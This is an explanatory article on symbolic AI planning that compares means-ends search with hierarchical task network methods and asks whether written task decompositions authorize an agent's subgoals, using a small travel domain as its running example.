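# Written task decompositions and means-ends search in symbolic planners: which subgoals are authorized?

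## Where a symbolic planner's subgoals come from

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. In symbolic planning, a person writes explicit statements describing the relevant part of the world and the steps an agent can take, and a program called a planner works out which steps to take and in what order. Planners usually build a plan by way of subgoals, which are conditions to achieve or smaller tasks to perform for the sake of the assigned goal or task. Some planners take their subgoals from decompositions that a person wrote beforehand. Others derive them by searching through the available steps for ones that would help.

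An example in *Hybrid Planning for Partially Hierarchical Domains* (Kambhampati, Mali and Srivastava, 1998) shows why it might matter where a subgoal comes from. An agent has to get from Phoenix to San Francisco. It can take a bus or a train, with or without buying a ticket, or it can hitchhike. The person who described this domain also wrote instructions for traveling, which say to go by bus or train and to buy a ticket. Hitchhiking or riding the bus without paying would also get the agent to San Francisco, but Kambhampati and colleagues accept neither plan, because neither fits the instructions. This could easily be read as a point about authority. Someone authorized the agent to buy a bus ticket by writing the purchase into the instructions, and nobody authorized it to hitchhike. Whether that reading holds up depends a good deal on what such instructions are and who wrote them.

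### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In the travel domain (a domain is the planner's description of its world) the agent starts in a state that contains At(Phx), and any fact missing from the state counts as false. A *goal* is a condition that the last state must satisfy, here At(SF). An *action*, or primitive task, is a step that the agent can execute directly. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, describe each action by its preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take the step, and by its effects. The effects come as an add list of facts that become true and a delete list of facts that stop being true. In the formulation of Georgievski and Aiello (2014), in *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, executing an action *a* in a state *s* produces the new state

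(*s* \ delete(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

which is the old set of facts, minus the deleted ones, plus the added ones.

The travel domain has seven actions of this kind.

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getin(bus, Phx) | At(Phx) | In(bus) | At(Phx) |
| Buyticket(bus) | have(money) | have(busticket) | nothing |
| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus) | At(SF) | In(bus) |
| Getin(train, Phx) | At(Phx) | In(train) | At(Phx) |
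| Buyticket(train) | have(money) | have(trainticket) | nothing |
| Getout(train, SF) | In(train) | At(SF) | In(train) |
| Hitchhike(Phx, SF) | At(Phx) | At(SF) | At(Phx) |

Kambhampati and colleagues write out only the bus journey in full, which supplies the need for money, the bus ticket, the agent's presence on the bus between boarding and getting out, and its arrival. They also list getting off the train and hitchhiking among the steps that can achieve At(SF), and mention that buying a train ticket yields one. The remaining entries are additions: the agent must be in Phoenix to board or hitchhike there, the train works like the bus, and each step deletes the location that it ends. Including have(money) in the initial state is also an addition, and for simplicity buying a ticket does not use the money up.

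No action in the table has a ticket among its preconditions. Kambhampati and colleagues treat traveling without a ticket as a possible way to arrive, so a ticket cannot be a physical requirement for getting out in San Francisco. The ticket enters the domain only through the written instructions for going by bus or train.

A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is taken. The plan achieves the goal if the final state contains the goal. For example, boarding the bus turns the state {At(Phx), have(money)} into {In(bus), have(money)}, and from there the agent can get out in San Francisco. *Means-ends search* derives subgoals from descriptions of the actions' preconditions and effects alone. Getting out of the bus would achieve At(SF) but requires In(bus), so In(bus) becomes a subgoal.

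### Written decompositions

Besides its seven actions, the domain contains three *compound tasks*: Travel, Gobybus and GobyTrain. An agent cannot execute a compound task directly. A planner must replace it with smaller tasks, and a *method* is a written rule that states which smaller tasks may replace it. Georgievski and Aiello define a method as a pair: a compound task and a task network, meaning a set of tasks together with constraints on them, such as their order. The travel domain has four methods:

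- Travel(Phx, SF) may become Gobybus(Phx, SF).
- Travel(Phx, SF) may become GobyTrain(Phx, SF).
- Gobybus(Phx, SF) may become Getin(bus, Phx), Buyticket(bus) and Getout(bus, SF), in that order. The agent must stay on the bus and keep the ticket until it gets out.
- GobyTrain(Phx, SF) may become the same three steps with a train. Kambhampati and colleagues draw this method but do not spell out its constraints, so these too follow the bus.

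No method includes hitchhiking. Planners that replace compound tasks in this way are called hierarchical task network (HTN) planners, and the older literature calls their methods "reduction schemas". An HTN planner's subgoals come from its methods. Buying a bus ticket gets into the plan because the method for Gobybus lists it, although no other action's description requires it.

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which decide what to do next while acting, also rely on written decompositions. They store these in a *plan library*, where each plan has a trigger, a context condition and a body of steps. In the travel domain, a plan's trigger might be the goal of being in San Francisco, its context condition that the agent is in Phoenix and has money, and its body the three steps of the bus journey.

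### Who assigns and who writes

The *principal* is the person or body that the agent acts for and that assigns its goal or task. In the example, the principal is whoever wants the agent in San Francisco. The *designer* is whoever wrote the actions, methods or plans. One person can be both. Planning researchers use the word "user" for either. Aiello and Georgievski mean the principal when they write that planning systems act to satisfy "the goal of their user". When Kambhampati and colleagues require a plan to respect "user-intent", the user is the domain writer, and so the designer.

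The principal and the designer are often different people. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) imagine a robot that assists an astronaut on a space station. The astronaut acts as principal by asking for a wrench, but someone else wrote the procedures for planning a route and following it. In *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner*, Tate (1976) divides the designer's role among many people in the building trade. Someone at the top decides that a house needs walls and a roof, services, and decoration. That person may know nothing about how to do some of these jobs and asks experts, who may in turn hand parts of the work to more specialized experts. Each can describe a task without knowing exactly how the others have described theirs. A principal who orders a house from such a system may never have seen most of the steps the planner puts into the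 plan.

### A goal to achieve and a task to perform

A principal can assign a goal, such as being in San Francisco, or a task, such as traveling there in an approved way. Erol, Hendler and Nau point out in *UMCP* that buying a house achieves the goal of having one but does not perform the task of building one. They also give the example of a round trip to New York, which is hard to express as a goal about the final state because the traveler ends up where the trip began. In the travel domain, hitchhiking achieves At(SF) but does not perform Travel(Phx, SF), because no method decomposes that task into hitchhiking.

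The two kinds of assignment also differ when there is nothing left to achieve. Nonlin, the planner that Tate (1977) describes in *Generating Project Networks*, labels the items in an unfinished plan as goals or actions (its "actions" include compound tasks). For a goal, Nonlin first checks whether the condition is already true at that point, or whether reordering the steps would make it true, and tries to expand the goal only if both checks fail. For an action, which is a command to do something, it skips these checks and tries to expand the action immediately. So an agent that is already in San Francisco has achieved At(SF) without doing anything, but being there doesn't mean it has taken a bus from Phoenix.

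*Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2019) describes a form of HTN planning in which an initial compound task replaces the goal. A solution is any executable sequence of actions that the planner can derive from that task by applying methods. The travel domain is an intermediate case. Kambhampati and colleagues give their planner the goal At(SF), but they also let compound tasks have effects, and At(SF) is an effect of Travel. The planner can therefore add Travel to achieve the goal, then decompose it using methods.

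### A short history

Means-ends search is the oldest of these techniques. Newell and Simon (1958) presented the General Problem Solver, or GPS, in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program*. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), adopted its strategy in *STRIPS* for a planner that was to control a robot as it navigated and rearranged objects. The planner looks for differences between the present situation and the goal, then for operators (actions, in the terms used above) that would reduce them. If a relevant operator is not yet applicable, the planner next tries to make it applicable. The planner can therefore generate a subgoal that nobody listed, since the designer stated only what each operator requires and what it changes.

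The add and delete lists in the travel table follow the same design. An earlier system by Green expressed the results of actions in pure logic and needed special axioms for the facts that each action left unchanged, such as the fact that other objects stay where they are when the robot moves. Nilsson and Fikes instead named only the facts that an operator affects and assumed that the rest stay the same.

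Written decompositions go back to NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies). In *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, Sacerdoti (1975) states that the major goal was to store expertise about a particular kind of task and impart it to a person doing the work. Tate recounts that in the project that used NOAH, this person was an apprentice mechanical engineer at a workbench, typically doing a job such as assembling an air compressor. The system first asked for a high-level step. If the step was beyond the apprentice, the system used the experts' knowledge to break it down further. NOAH's other novelty was to leave the steps of a plan unordered until there was a reason to order them (Sacerdoti 1975, *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*). Tate (1983) traced all work on such "non-linear" hierarchic planners back to NOAH.

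Nonlin followed at Edinburgh about a year later. Its entry for decorating a house lists six jobs, from fastening plasterboard to painting, and sorts their conditions by who is responsible for meeting them. The flooring must be finished before the carpentry, and the decorating entry itself provides for that. The rough plumbing must be in place before the plasterboard goes up, but the plumbing is someone else's job. Nonlin may schedule the decorating after the plumbing, but even if it finds the plumbing condition unmet, it may not add plumbing work to the plan on the decorator's account. Tate explains that this restriction keeps redundant steps out of the network and leaves jobs to the appropriate experts. Some years later Erol and colleagues gave HTN planning a formal semantics and a planning procedure, UMCP, that they proved sound and complete.

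The Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) of Georgeff and Lansky introduced plan libraries. In their view, existing planners relied too much on constructing plans from knowledge of primitive actions, although many plans are acquired by being told, by learning or by training. Search could also take exponential time, which is too slow for a robot that must respond to a malfunction light. PRS therefore works from written procedures. Each has a body of subgoals to achieve and an invocation condition, which covers what later systems split into trigger and context. Georgeff and Lansky had already argued in *Procedural Knowledge* (1986) that much commonsense knowledge of the world consists of procedures for achieving particular goals.

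### Two claims about authority

Researchers have not agreed on what a written decomposition is. According to Höller and colleagues, planning researchers around 2000 saw hierarchies almost exclusively as advice that made a planner faster, in the form of recipes for a given objective. Researchers now also use hierarchies to describe how the domain itself works. In a transport problem, for instance, the methods can keep track of where each truck is, and the actions make no sense without those methods. *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) compares decompositions to "standard operating procedures", and Kambhampati and colleagues see them as the designer's prescriptions about what makes a good plan. Although a hint that speeds up search does not authorize anything, a standard operating procedure might authorize actions inside an organization that has adopted it.

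The idea from the Phoenix example consists of two claims. The first is that writing a decomposition authorizes the subgoals in it, meaning that someone with the power to grant permission has given it for that step in those circumstances. If that is right, the agent may buy a bus ticket because the designer included the purchase in the method for going by bus. The second claim is that subgoals found by search are not authorized. An agent that worked out for itself that it could hitchhike to San Francisco would then lack authorization to do so, even though its principal assigned the goal and its designer listed hitchhiking as one of its possible actions.

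## How means-ends search generates subgoals

Whether subgoals found by search lack authorization depends partly on how a planner finds them. Means-ends search, or means-ends analysis, repeats a few steps:

1. Compare the current state with the goal, and stop if every goal condition holds.
2. Pick a condition that does not hold yet.
3. Find an action that would make it true.
4. If the action's preconditions hold, apply the action and go back to the first step. If some do not, make those the new subgoals and work on them in the same way.

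Applying an action during the search only means computing the state that would result. The agent does not act until the plan is finished. Often several actions could supply the missing condition, so the planner tries one and can return to the others.

### The search in STRIPS

Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver used this strategy, and Fikes and Nilsson's STRIPS combined it with a theorem prover, a program that looks for logical proofs. STRIPS describes the world in logical formulas and first tries to prove the goal from them. If the proof succeeds, the goal already holds. If it fails, STRIPS treats the unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal. An operator is relevant if its effects would let the proof continue, and its preconditions become the next subgoal. Suppose a robot at location a has to go to location b. The operator for moving from some place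 m to b is relevant, so the new subgoal is for the robot to be at m. STRIPS can satisfy this immediately by setting m to a.

Nilsson and Fikes also trace a harder problem by hand. The robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is for B to be at k and for C to be anywhere except c. There are two operators, one for going from place to place and one for pushing an object from place to place, which requires the robot to be where the object is. The search runs as follows:

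- C is still at c, so pushing C somewhere is relevant. The robot would have to be at c, and this becomes a subgoal.
- Going from a to c achieves the subgoal. The robot can now push C, but STRIPS leaves the destination open for the moment.
- B is not yet at k. Pushing it there would help, but the robot would have to be at b.
- Pushing C to b would take the robot to b as well, so STRIPS fills in b as the destination.

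The finished plan is to go to c, push C to b, and push B from b to k. The goal requires only that box C leave c, not that it end up at b, and the push operator allows any destination. The plan pushes C to b because the robot needs to be at b for its next step.

Means-ends search works from the parts of the goal that are not yet satisfied, which keeps many irrelevant actions out of the search. A simpler program could apply every possible action to the initial state, then to each resulting state, until it reached the goal. Nilsson and Fikes decided against this because a robot may have many applicable operators at any moment, and the tree of possible states would become too large.

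### What counts as a solution

Planning from actions alone has a standard formal definition. In the notation of Kambhampati and colleagues, a classical planning problem is a triple ⟨I, G, A⟩, where I is the initial state, G is the goal and A is the set of actions. A sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ from A is a solution if there are states s₀, …, sₙ such that

- s₀ = I,
- pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n,
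- sᵢ is the state that executing aᵢ in sᵢ₋₁ produces, for every i from 1 to n, and
- G ⊆ sₙ.

Aiello and Georgievski list some simplifying assumptions behind the word "classical". The planner knows the initial state completely, each action has exactly one outcome, nothing changes unless the agent acts, and a plan either satisfies the goal or does not.

Under this criterion, any executable sequence that reaches the goal is a solution, regardless of where its steps came from or what else they bring about. HTN methods add a further condition, which rules out some of these sequences. Aiello and Georgievski describe basic search algorithms that are sound and complete, meaning that they return only solutions and will find one if any exists. A complete planner will therefore return a plan that includes hitchhiking if hitchhiking is the only way to reach San Francisco.

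### Three ways to San Francisco

The travel domain is small enough to search by hand, and the easiest way is to work backward from the goal. An action is relevant to a set of conditions *g* if it adds at least one of them and deletes none. Choosing a relevant action *a* as the last step replaces *g* with

(*g* \ add(*a*)) ∪ pre(*a*),

which is what must hold just before *a*. The search ends when all the remaining conditions hold in the initial state, here {At(Phx), have(money)}.

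Three actions add At(SF), so the search has three branches.

| Action that achieves At(SF) | Its precondition | Action that achieves the precondition | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus) | Getin(bus, Phx) | At(Phx), true at the start |
| Getout(train, SF) | In(train) | Getin(train, Phx) | At(Phx), true at the start |
| Hitchhike(Phx, SF) | At(Phx) | none needed | At(Phx), true at the start |

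The resulting plans are to hitchhike, to ride the bus without a ticket, and to ride the train without a ticket. These are the only solutions without a needless step.

Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp (2025), in *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning*, call a plan perfectly justified if it has no needless actions, meaning that removing any one or more of its actions leaves a sequence that no longer solves the problem. Checking actions one at a time can miss needless ones. In one of their examples, a robot arm has to stack block B on block A, but the plan begins by picking up block C and stacking it on D. Removing only the first step leaves the arm with no block to put on D, and removing only the second leaves it still holding C when it should pick up B. Removing both steps leaves a shorter plan that works.

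In the designer's model, neither the goal nor any action requires a bus ticket, so backward search never considers buying one. The ordinary plan of boarding the bus, buying a ticket and getting out is still a solution, because the agent can execute it and it ends in San Francisco. The plan also works if the agent buys a train ticket instead, or buys ten bus tickets, which is possible because buying a ticket does not use up the agent's money.

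Planners often return plans with needless steps. Salerno and colleagues found that half the actions in one planner's solutions for a data network domain were redundant, as were 55% of another planner's actions in a hiking domain. An earlier paper, *Eliminating Redundant Actions from Plans using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2023), reports that removing steps lowered the total action cost of 283 out of 700 plans from leading planners. A planner might therefore happen to include buying a ticket, but a program that removes redundant actions would take that step out. One such method keeps an action only if a chain of causal links connects it to the goal. A causal link exists when one action produces a fact that a later action needs. Boarding the bus is linked in this way to getting out, but buying the ticket produces nothing that a later action needs. A planner that minimizes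 the number of steps would not take the bus at all, because hitchhiking takes only one step.

### Subgoals in planners that search forward

Many later planners search forward from the initial state. Aiello and Georgievski explain that forward search deals with one complete state at a time, whereas backward search deals with sets of states, for which good heuristics are hard to design. A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal, and planners use it to focus the search on promising actions.

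FF, the most successful automatic planner at the 2000 planning competition, uses means-ends reasoning in its heuristic. It simplifies the problem by ignoring every action's delete list, which contains the facts the action makes false, so an agent who boards the bus is also still in Phoenix (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011, *The FF Planning System*). FF can solve this simplified problem quickly. It works out which facts the agent could make true after one step, two steps and so on, until all the goal conditions appear. It then works backward, choosing an action for each goal condition and making that action's preconditions new goals one step earlier. FF uses the number of actions chosen as its estimate of the distance to the goal.

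In the travel domain, the estimate for the initial state is 1, because hitchhiking alone reaches the goal. Buying a ticket leaves the estimate at 1, and so does boarding the bus, since the agent still has to get out. Of these actions, only hitchhiking lowers the estimate to 0, so a planner that follows the lowest estimate would hitchhike.

*The LAMA Planner* (2014) uses "subgoal" in yet another sense. LAMA looks for landmarks, which are subgoals that every plan must achieve, and estimates the distance to the goal by counting the landmarks that remain. Being on the bus is not a landmark in the travel domain because an agent can also take the train or hitchhike.

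The word "subgoal" therefore does not always refer to a step in a planner's algorithm, but we can still identify subgoals from the finished plan. If the plan has the agent board a bus and then get out, boarding makes In(bus) true, which getting out requires. The agent achieves In(bus) in order to achieve At(SF), regardless of how the planner searched.

### What the designer still controls

A planner can only work with what the designer has described, starting with the vocabulary. The travel domain can express whether the agent has a bus ticket, but it has no term for whether a driver agreed to give the agent a lift or whether hitchhiking is legal on that road. The planner therefore represents two situations that differ only in these respects as the same state.

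The designer also chooses the actions. Deleting Hitchhike(Phx, SF) from the domain would remove hitchhiking from every plan. Even if the principal assigns the goal, they have to state it in the designer's vocabulary.

Changing the goal has limited effect because a condition on the final state does not determine how the agent gets there. Suppose the principal wants the agent to pay for its journey, and so asks for both At(SF) and have(busticket). The agent could then buy a bus ticket and hitchhike. That plan satisfies the new goal and contains no needless step, because the goal requires the agent to have a ticket but not to travel by bus.

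A precondition on getting out can make this connection, because the written method requires the agent to keep its ticket until then. Getout(bus, SF) now requires have(busticket) as well as In(bus), and Getout(train, SF) requires have(trainticket) as well as In(train). When the planner works backward from At(SF) by bus, it now generates two subgoals, In(bus) and have(busticket). Buying a ticket achieves the second and requires money, which the agent has.

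| Plan | Original actions | With the ticket precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchhike | Solution | Solution |
| Bus without a ticket | Solution | Not executable |
| Train without a ticket | Solution | Not executable |
| Bus with a bus ticket | Solution with a needless step | Solution |
| Train with a train ticket | Solution with a needless step | Solution |

The new precondition, that the agent must have a ticket to get out, rules out the two ticketless rides, so the purchase is no longer needless. Hitchhiking is still a solution, and would be the only one if the agent started without money. The planner may also place the purchase before boarding, although the written method puts boarding first, because the agent only needs to have the ticket by the time it gets out.

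Researchers have built tools to help designers make this kind of correction. The one in *Told You That Will Not Work*, by Lin, Grastien and colleagues, corrects a domain using plans that the designer knows to be feasible or infeasible. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (2026) requires that, in the corrected domain, the agent can execute an infeasible plan up to the point of failure, but not the action at that point (PDDL is the standard language for writing planning domains). A designer could submit "board the bus, get out in San Francisco" as a plan that should fail at its second step, and adding the ticket precondition would be a suitable repair. The repairs in that paper may not introduce new predicates, which are the basic terms of the vocabulary. The ticket repair needs none because the travel domain can already express bus tickets, but requiring a driver's consent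 would need a new one.

Lin and colleagues are concerned with plans that would not work, but riding without a ticket might work. A designer who adds the ticket precondition is writing a rule into the domain as though it were a physical fact, and the planner treats the two alike. Suppose the agent is already on the bus but has neither a ticket nor any money. The revised domain contains no plan that gets it to San Francisco, even though it could stay on the bus and get out there. An explicit prohibition on ticketless travel would separate what the agent cannot do from what it is not allowed to do.

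### In what sense the search is open-ended

De Silva, Padgham and Sardina write in *HTN-Like Solutions for Classical Planning Problems* that agents sometimes need to plan from first principles to "devise novel recipes, not already supplied". Even in a novel recipe, every step belongs by definition to the set A of actions that the designer described. The planner can order these actions in ways that nobody listed and use them for purposes that nobody had in mind, but it cannot add an action to the set.

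In backward search, every subgoal is either part of the goal or a precondition of some action. In the travel domain, In(bus) became a subgoal because the designer had listed it as a precondition for getting out of the bus. The planner matches one action's effects with another's preconditions to work out that an agent should board a bus to reach San Francisco, which the designer never wrote in any action description.

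Nilsson and Fikes saw the search in much the same way, as a means of discovering how existing operators "can be chained together to solve even more difficult problems". They expected STRIPS to become more powerful as its users defined more operators. They also hoped that STRIPS would eventually define new operators itself, but these would represent solutions it had already found. Any robot routine for these operators would be a sequence of existing routines.

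Some subgoals are easier for a designer to foresee than others. Hitchhiking is easy to foresee in the travel domain, since the designer wrote an action whose stated effect is to get the agent from Phoenix to San Francisco. Pushing box C to b is harder to foresee, because the designer described pushing in general and left the planner to fill in the object and the places. Aiello and Georgievski give a freight transport example in which a designer describes a single action for loading a container onto a truck. With 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, that description covers 45 million possible actions. The designer supplied all of these actions but cannot have considered each one, let alone every order in which a planner might combine them.

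## How HTN methods fix which plans count as solutions

A classical planner accepts any executable sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An HTN planner also requires that the sequence result from decomposing the assigned task with the written methods. A designer can therefore exclude a plan by writing no method that leads to it, without removing any action from the domain.

### The problem and the solution criterion

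Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, define an HTN planning problem as a tuple (L, C, O, M, c_I, s_I). In the travel domain, the tuple's six parts are as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the travel domain |
|---|---|---|
| L | Facts | At(Phx), At(SF), In(bus), In(train), have(money), have(busticket), have(trainticket) |
| C | Compound task names | Travel, Gobybus, GobyTrain |
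| O | Primitive task names, each with preconditions, an add list and a delete list | The seven actions |
| M | Methods | The four methods |
| c_I | Initial task | Travel(Phx, SF) |
| s_I | Initial state | At(Phx), have(money) |

Other definitions start from an initial task network instead of a single initial task. This makes little difference, because a designer can always add one compound task and one method that decomposes it into the desired network.

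A *task network* is a triple (T, ≺, α). T is a set of identifiers, ≺ is a partial order on them, and α maps each identifier to a task name. The identifiers are necessary because a network may contain the same task twice, for example if an agent has to buy two tickets. In the method for Gobybus, T is {t₁, t₂, t₃}, the order is t₁ ≺ t₂ ≺ t₃, and α maps the three identifiers to Getin(bus, Phx), Buyticket(bus) and Getout(bus, SF). The method also requires the agent to stay on the bus and keep its ticket, but these constraints have no effect here because no action takes a ticket away and the agent leaves the bus only by getting out.

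Decomposing a task means replacing it with a copy of a method's network. The new tasks inherit the old task's place in the order, so anything that had to come before the old task must now come before all of the new ones, and likewise for anything that had to come after it. A task network is a solution if it meets two conditions:

- It contains only primitive tasks, and the agent can execute them from s_I in some order that respects ≺.
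- Repeated decomposition of c_I produces it.

Neither condition includes a goal. In *HDDL*, Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) propose a standard language for hierarchical planning problems that lets a designer add a goal condition, but they note that leaving it out makes sense. In the travel domain, every decomposition of Travel ends with the agent getting out in San Francisco, so At(SF) becomes true without a goal condition. But only the methods ensure this. If the designer forgot the last step of the bus method, a plan that left the agent on the bus would be a solution.

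### Decomposition with backtracking

When the tasks are in a fixed order, a planner can work through them from first to last. It keeps a list of remaining tasks, the current state and the plan so far:

1. If the list is empty, return the plan.
2. If the first task is primitive and its preconditions hold, add it to the plan, update the state and remove the task from the list.
3. If the first task is compound, choose a method for it and put the method's subtasks in its place at the front of the list.
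4. If the planner cannot proceed, go back to the most recent choice of method and try another. If no untried method remains, report that there is no plan.

The first three steps follow *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (2025), where methods also have preconditions that must hold before the planner can use them. The fourth step is backtracking. Kambhampati and colleagues let their planner backtrack over the choice of method, but not over the choice of which compound task to replace next. The planner must eventually replace every compound task, so it loses no plans by starting with one rather than another. It could lose a plan by choosing one method and never trying the others.

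If the planner tries the bus first, the search in the travel domain looks like this.

| Remaining tasks | State | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Travel(Phx, SF) | At(Phx), have(money) | Replace Travel with Gobybus |
| Gobybus(Phx, SF) | At(Phx), have(money) | Replace Gobybus with its three steps |
| Getin(bus, Phx), Buyticket(bus), Getout(bus, SF) | At(Phx), have(money) | Board the bus |
| Buyticket(bus), Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus), have(money) | Buy the ticket |
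| Getout(bus, SF) | In(bus), have(money), have(busticket) | Get out |
| None | At(SF), have(money), have(busticket) | Return the plan |

Choosing GobyTrain at the first step gives the corresponding train plan. There are no other choices, so these two plans are the only solutions.

Now suppose the agent has no money. The planner replaces Travel with Gobybus, boards the bus in its simulated state, and finds that the agent cannot buy a ticket. Gobybus has only one method, so the planner goes back to Travel and tries GobyTrain, which fails at the same step. The planner then reports that there is no plan. A classical planner with the same actions would still find the three ticketless plans. The HTN planner never tries hitchhiking because no method includes it. Its methods do include getting out of the bus, but only after buying a ticket.

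Methods do not have to fix the order of their subtasks. When they leave the order open, the planner must also decide which task to begin with, and it may interleave the steps of different tasks.

### Working plans that the methods exclude

The two solution criteria disagree about most plans in the travel domain. This table compares them for an agent that starts with money.

| Plan | Classical solution | HTN solution |
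|---|---|---|
| Hitchhike | Yes | No |
| Board the bus, get out | Yes | No |
| Board the train, get out | Yes | No |
| Board the bus, buy a bus ticket, get out | Yes, with a needless step | Yes |
| Board the train, buy a train ticket, get out | Yes, with a needless step | Yes |
| Buy a bus ticket, board the bus, get out | Yes, with a needless step | No |
| Board the bus, buy ten bus tickets, get out | Yes, with needless steps | No |

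The methods exclude all three plans that have no unnecessary steps. If a program removed the redundant ticket purchase from the bus plan, the result would therefore no longer be an HTN solution. Behnke and colleagues mention this kind of optimization after planning as one reason to check plans against the methods.

The designer presumably wanted to exclude the ticketless rides. The method also excludes buying a bus ticket before boarding, because it puts boarding first, though there is less obvious reason to object to that plan. The designer could allow it by dropping the constraint t₁ ≺ t₂ and requiring only that both steps come before getting out.

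Designers can also use methods to prevent a planner from trying to achieve a missing condition. Erol, Hendler and Nau (1994), in *Complexity Results for HTN Planning*, give the example of an agent that has to be in New York. One option is to drive, but the agent has no driver's license. Learning to drive and getting a license would solve the problem, but a designer who finds this unacceptable can add a constraint to the method so that driving succeeds only if the agent already has a license. If it doesn't, the planner gives up on driving and tries another method.

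In means-ends search, by contrast, any unmet precondition can become a subgoal. The designer of an HTN method can choose whether to allow this for a given condition. The condition can go into the task network as a *goal task*, which the planner must find a way to achieve, or as a constraint, which must simply be true at that point. Erol and colleagues illustrate the difference with a method for moving a block v₁ onto a block v₂. The method needs to identify v₃, the block that v₁ is on, so it includes the constraint that v₁ is on v₃ just before the move. If this were a goal task, the planner could move v₁ onto some other block before moving it onto v₂.

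The same choice would arise in the travel domain if the designer added an action for selling a watch, with the effect have(money). Suppose the agent has a watch but no money, and getting out of the bus requires a ticket. Means-ends search would make have(money) a subgoal and could sell the watch to pay for the ticket. The HTN planner would still find no plan, because none of the four methods includes the sale or makes having money a goal task.

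### User intent and two kinds of completeness

Kambhampati and colleagues accept a plan only if it achieves the top-level goal and the planner can parse it, that is, group its steps into the compound tasks that the designer provided for that goal. They say such a plan respects *user intent*. Boarding the bus, buying a ticket and getting out is accepted because these steps form a Gobybus task, which in turn forms a Travel task. Hitchhiking is rejected because it belongs to no compound task.

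The planner needs extra restrictions when it starts from the goal At(SF) rather than from the task Travel. Six items in the domain can achieve At(SF): the three compound tasks, the two actions for getting out, and hitchhiking. If the planner chose Getout(bus, SF) directly, it would look for a way onto the bus and end up with the ticketless ride. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore have their planner ignore any of the six that appears in another's decomposition. This leaves Travel, whose methods are now the only way to introduce the bus and the train, and hitchhiking, which appears in no decomposition. To exclude hitchhiking, the designer must also declare that the methods cover every desirable way of achieving At(SF).

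Choosing the most abstract task can have odd results. In one example, an agent collects train tickets and has the goal have(trainticket). GobyTrain would achieve that goal because it includes buying a ticket, so an agent following the rule would take a train journey just to get the ticket. To prevent this, the designer marks some effects of a compound task as primary, and the planner may use the task only to achieve those. If arrival is the only primary effect of GobyTrain, the collector buys the ticket without taking the journey.

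As Kambhampati and colleagues use the term, user intent is something a reader infers from the methods. They write that we "can view" the methods as the designer's prescriptions, and the tutorial slides *Task Decomposition (HTN) Planning* similarly say that methods "can be seen as" encoding user intent. The inference is less secure for what the methods omit. A designer may have left out hitchhiking because it seemed unsafe, and buying a ticket before boarding because it never came to mind, but the solution criterion excludes both plans in the same way.

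This is why Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish two kinds of completeness. Methods have *schema completeness* if they cover all desirable solutions for all problems of interest. A planner has *planner completeness* if it can return every solution that the methods allow. Erol, Hendler and Nau proved in *Semantics for Hierarchical Task-Network Planning* (1994) that an algorithm can guarantee planner completeness. No algorithm can guarantee schema completeness, just as none can guarantee that the designer described the actions correctly.

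An HTN planner that fails to find the hitchhiking plan is therefore working correctly, even if the agent has no money and hitchhiking is the only lawful way to San Francisco. The methods are flawed only if the designer would have wanted the agent to hitchhike in that situation. The missing plan in which the agent buys its ticket before boarding looks more like a flaw in the methods, but the planner is still working correctly when it fails to find that plan.

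Someone has to find such gaps by testing the methods interactively, which Kambhampati and colleagues say can be tedious. They were surprised at how little the need for such testing was acknowledged in the literature on HTN applications. The one exception they name is Chien's work on a NASA image-processing system.

### Methods as a grammar

The word "parse" comes from the study of formal languages, and the comparison is close. A formal grammar has a start symbol and rules for replacing symbols until only words remain. In an HTN problem, the initial task plays the part of the start symbol, compound tasks are the symbols that still need replacing, actions are the words, and methods are the rules. The travel methods make a very small grammar:

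- Travel → Gobybus
- Travel → GobyTrain
- Gobybus → Getin(bus, Phx) Buyticket(bus) Getout(bus, SF)
- GobyTrain → Getin(train, Phx) Buyticket(train) Getout(train, SF)

This grammar generates two sentences, which are the two plans. Höller, Behnke and colleagues show in *Language Classification of Hierarchical Planning Problems* that a sequence of actions solves an HTN problem exactly when the methods generate it, regardless of the actions' preconditions and effects, and the agent can execute it. If the agent has no money, the methods still generate both sequences, but the agent can execute neither.

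A recursive method can generate infinitely many plans, just as a recursive grammar rule can generate infinitely many sentences. *HDDL* includes a delivery domain in which a truck has to get to a location. One method for this task is to get to an intermediate location first and then drive on from there. The first subtask is another instance of the same task, so the planner can use the method repeatedly. The designer allowed the truck to go by way of other places, and the planner decides which ones and how many. It may choose a depot that the designer never thought of, much as STRIPS chose where to push box C, but the subgoal of reaching that depot still comes from a written method.

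Because of this structure, methods can impose restrictions that preconditions and effects cannot. *Assessing the Expressivity of Planning Formalisms through the Comparison to Formal Languages* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2016) gives some very small examples. Suppose an agent must knock on a door exactly three times. An HTN method can list the action three times. In classical planning, the first knock makes everything on the action's add list true and everything else on its delete list false, so a second or third knock immediately afterward changes nothing. If three knocks reach the goal, so does one. A designer could get around this by defining three separate actions, each enabling the next, but no description of a single knocking action can require exactly three knocks.

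Their other example has three actions, a, b and c, which the agent may take in any order except abc. An HTN designer writes one method for each of the five permitted orders. To see why classical planning cannot do the same, suppose that all five are classical solutions:

- The agent can start with a, because acb is a solution.
- It can then take b. The solution bac begins with b, so b's preconditions hold at the start, and in cab the agent takes b immediately after a, so a does not destroy them.
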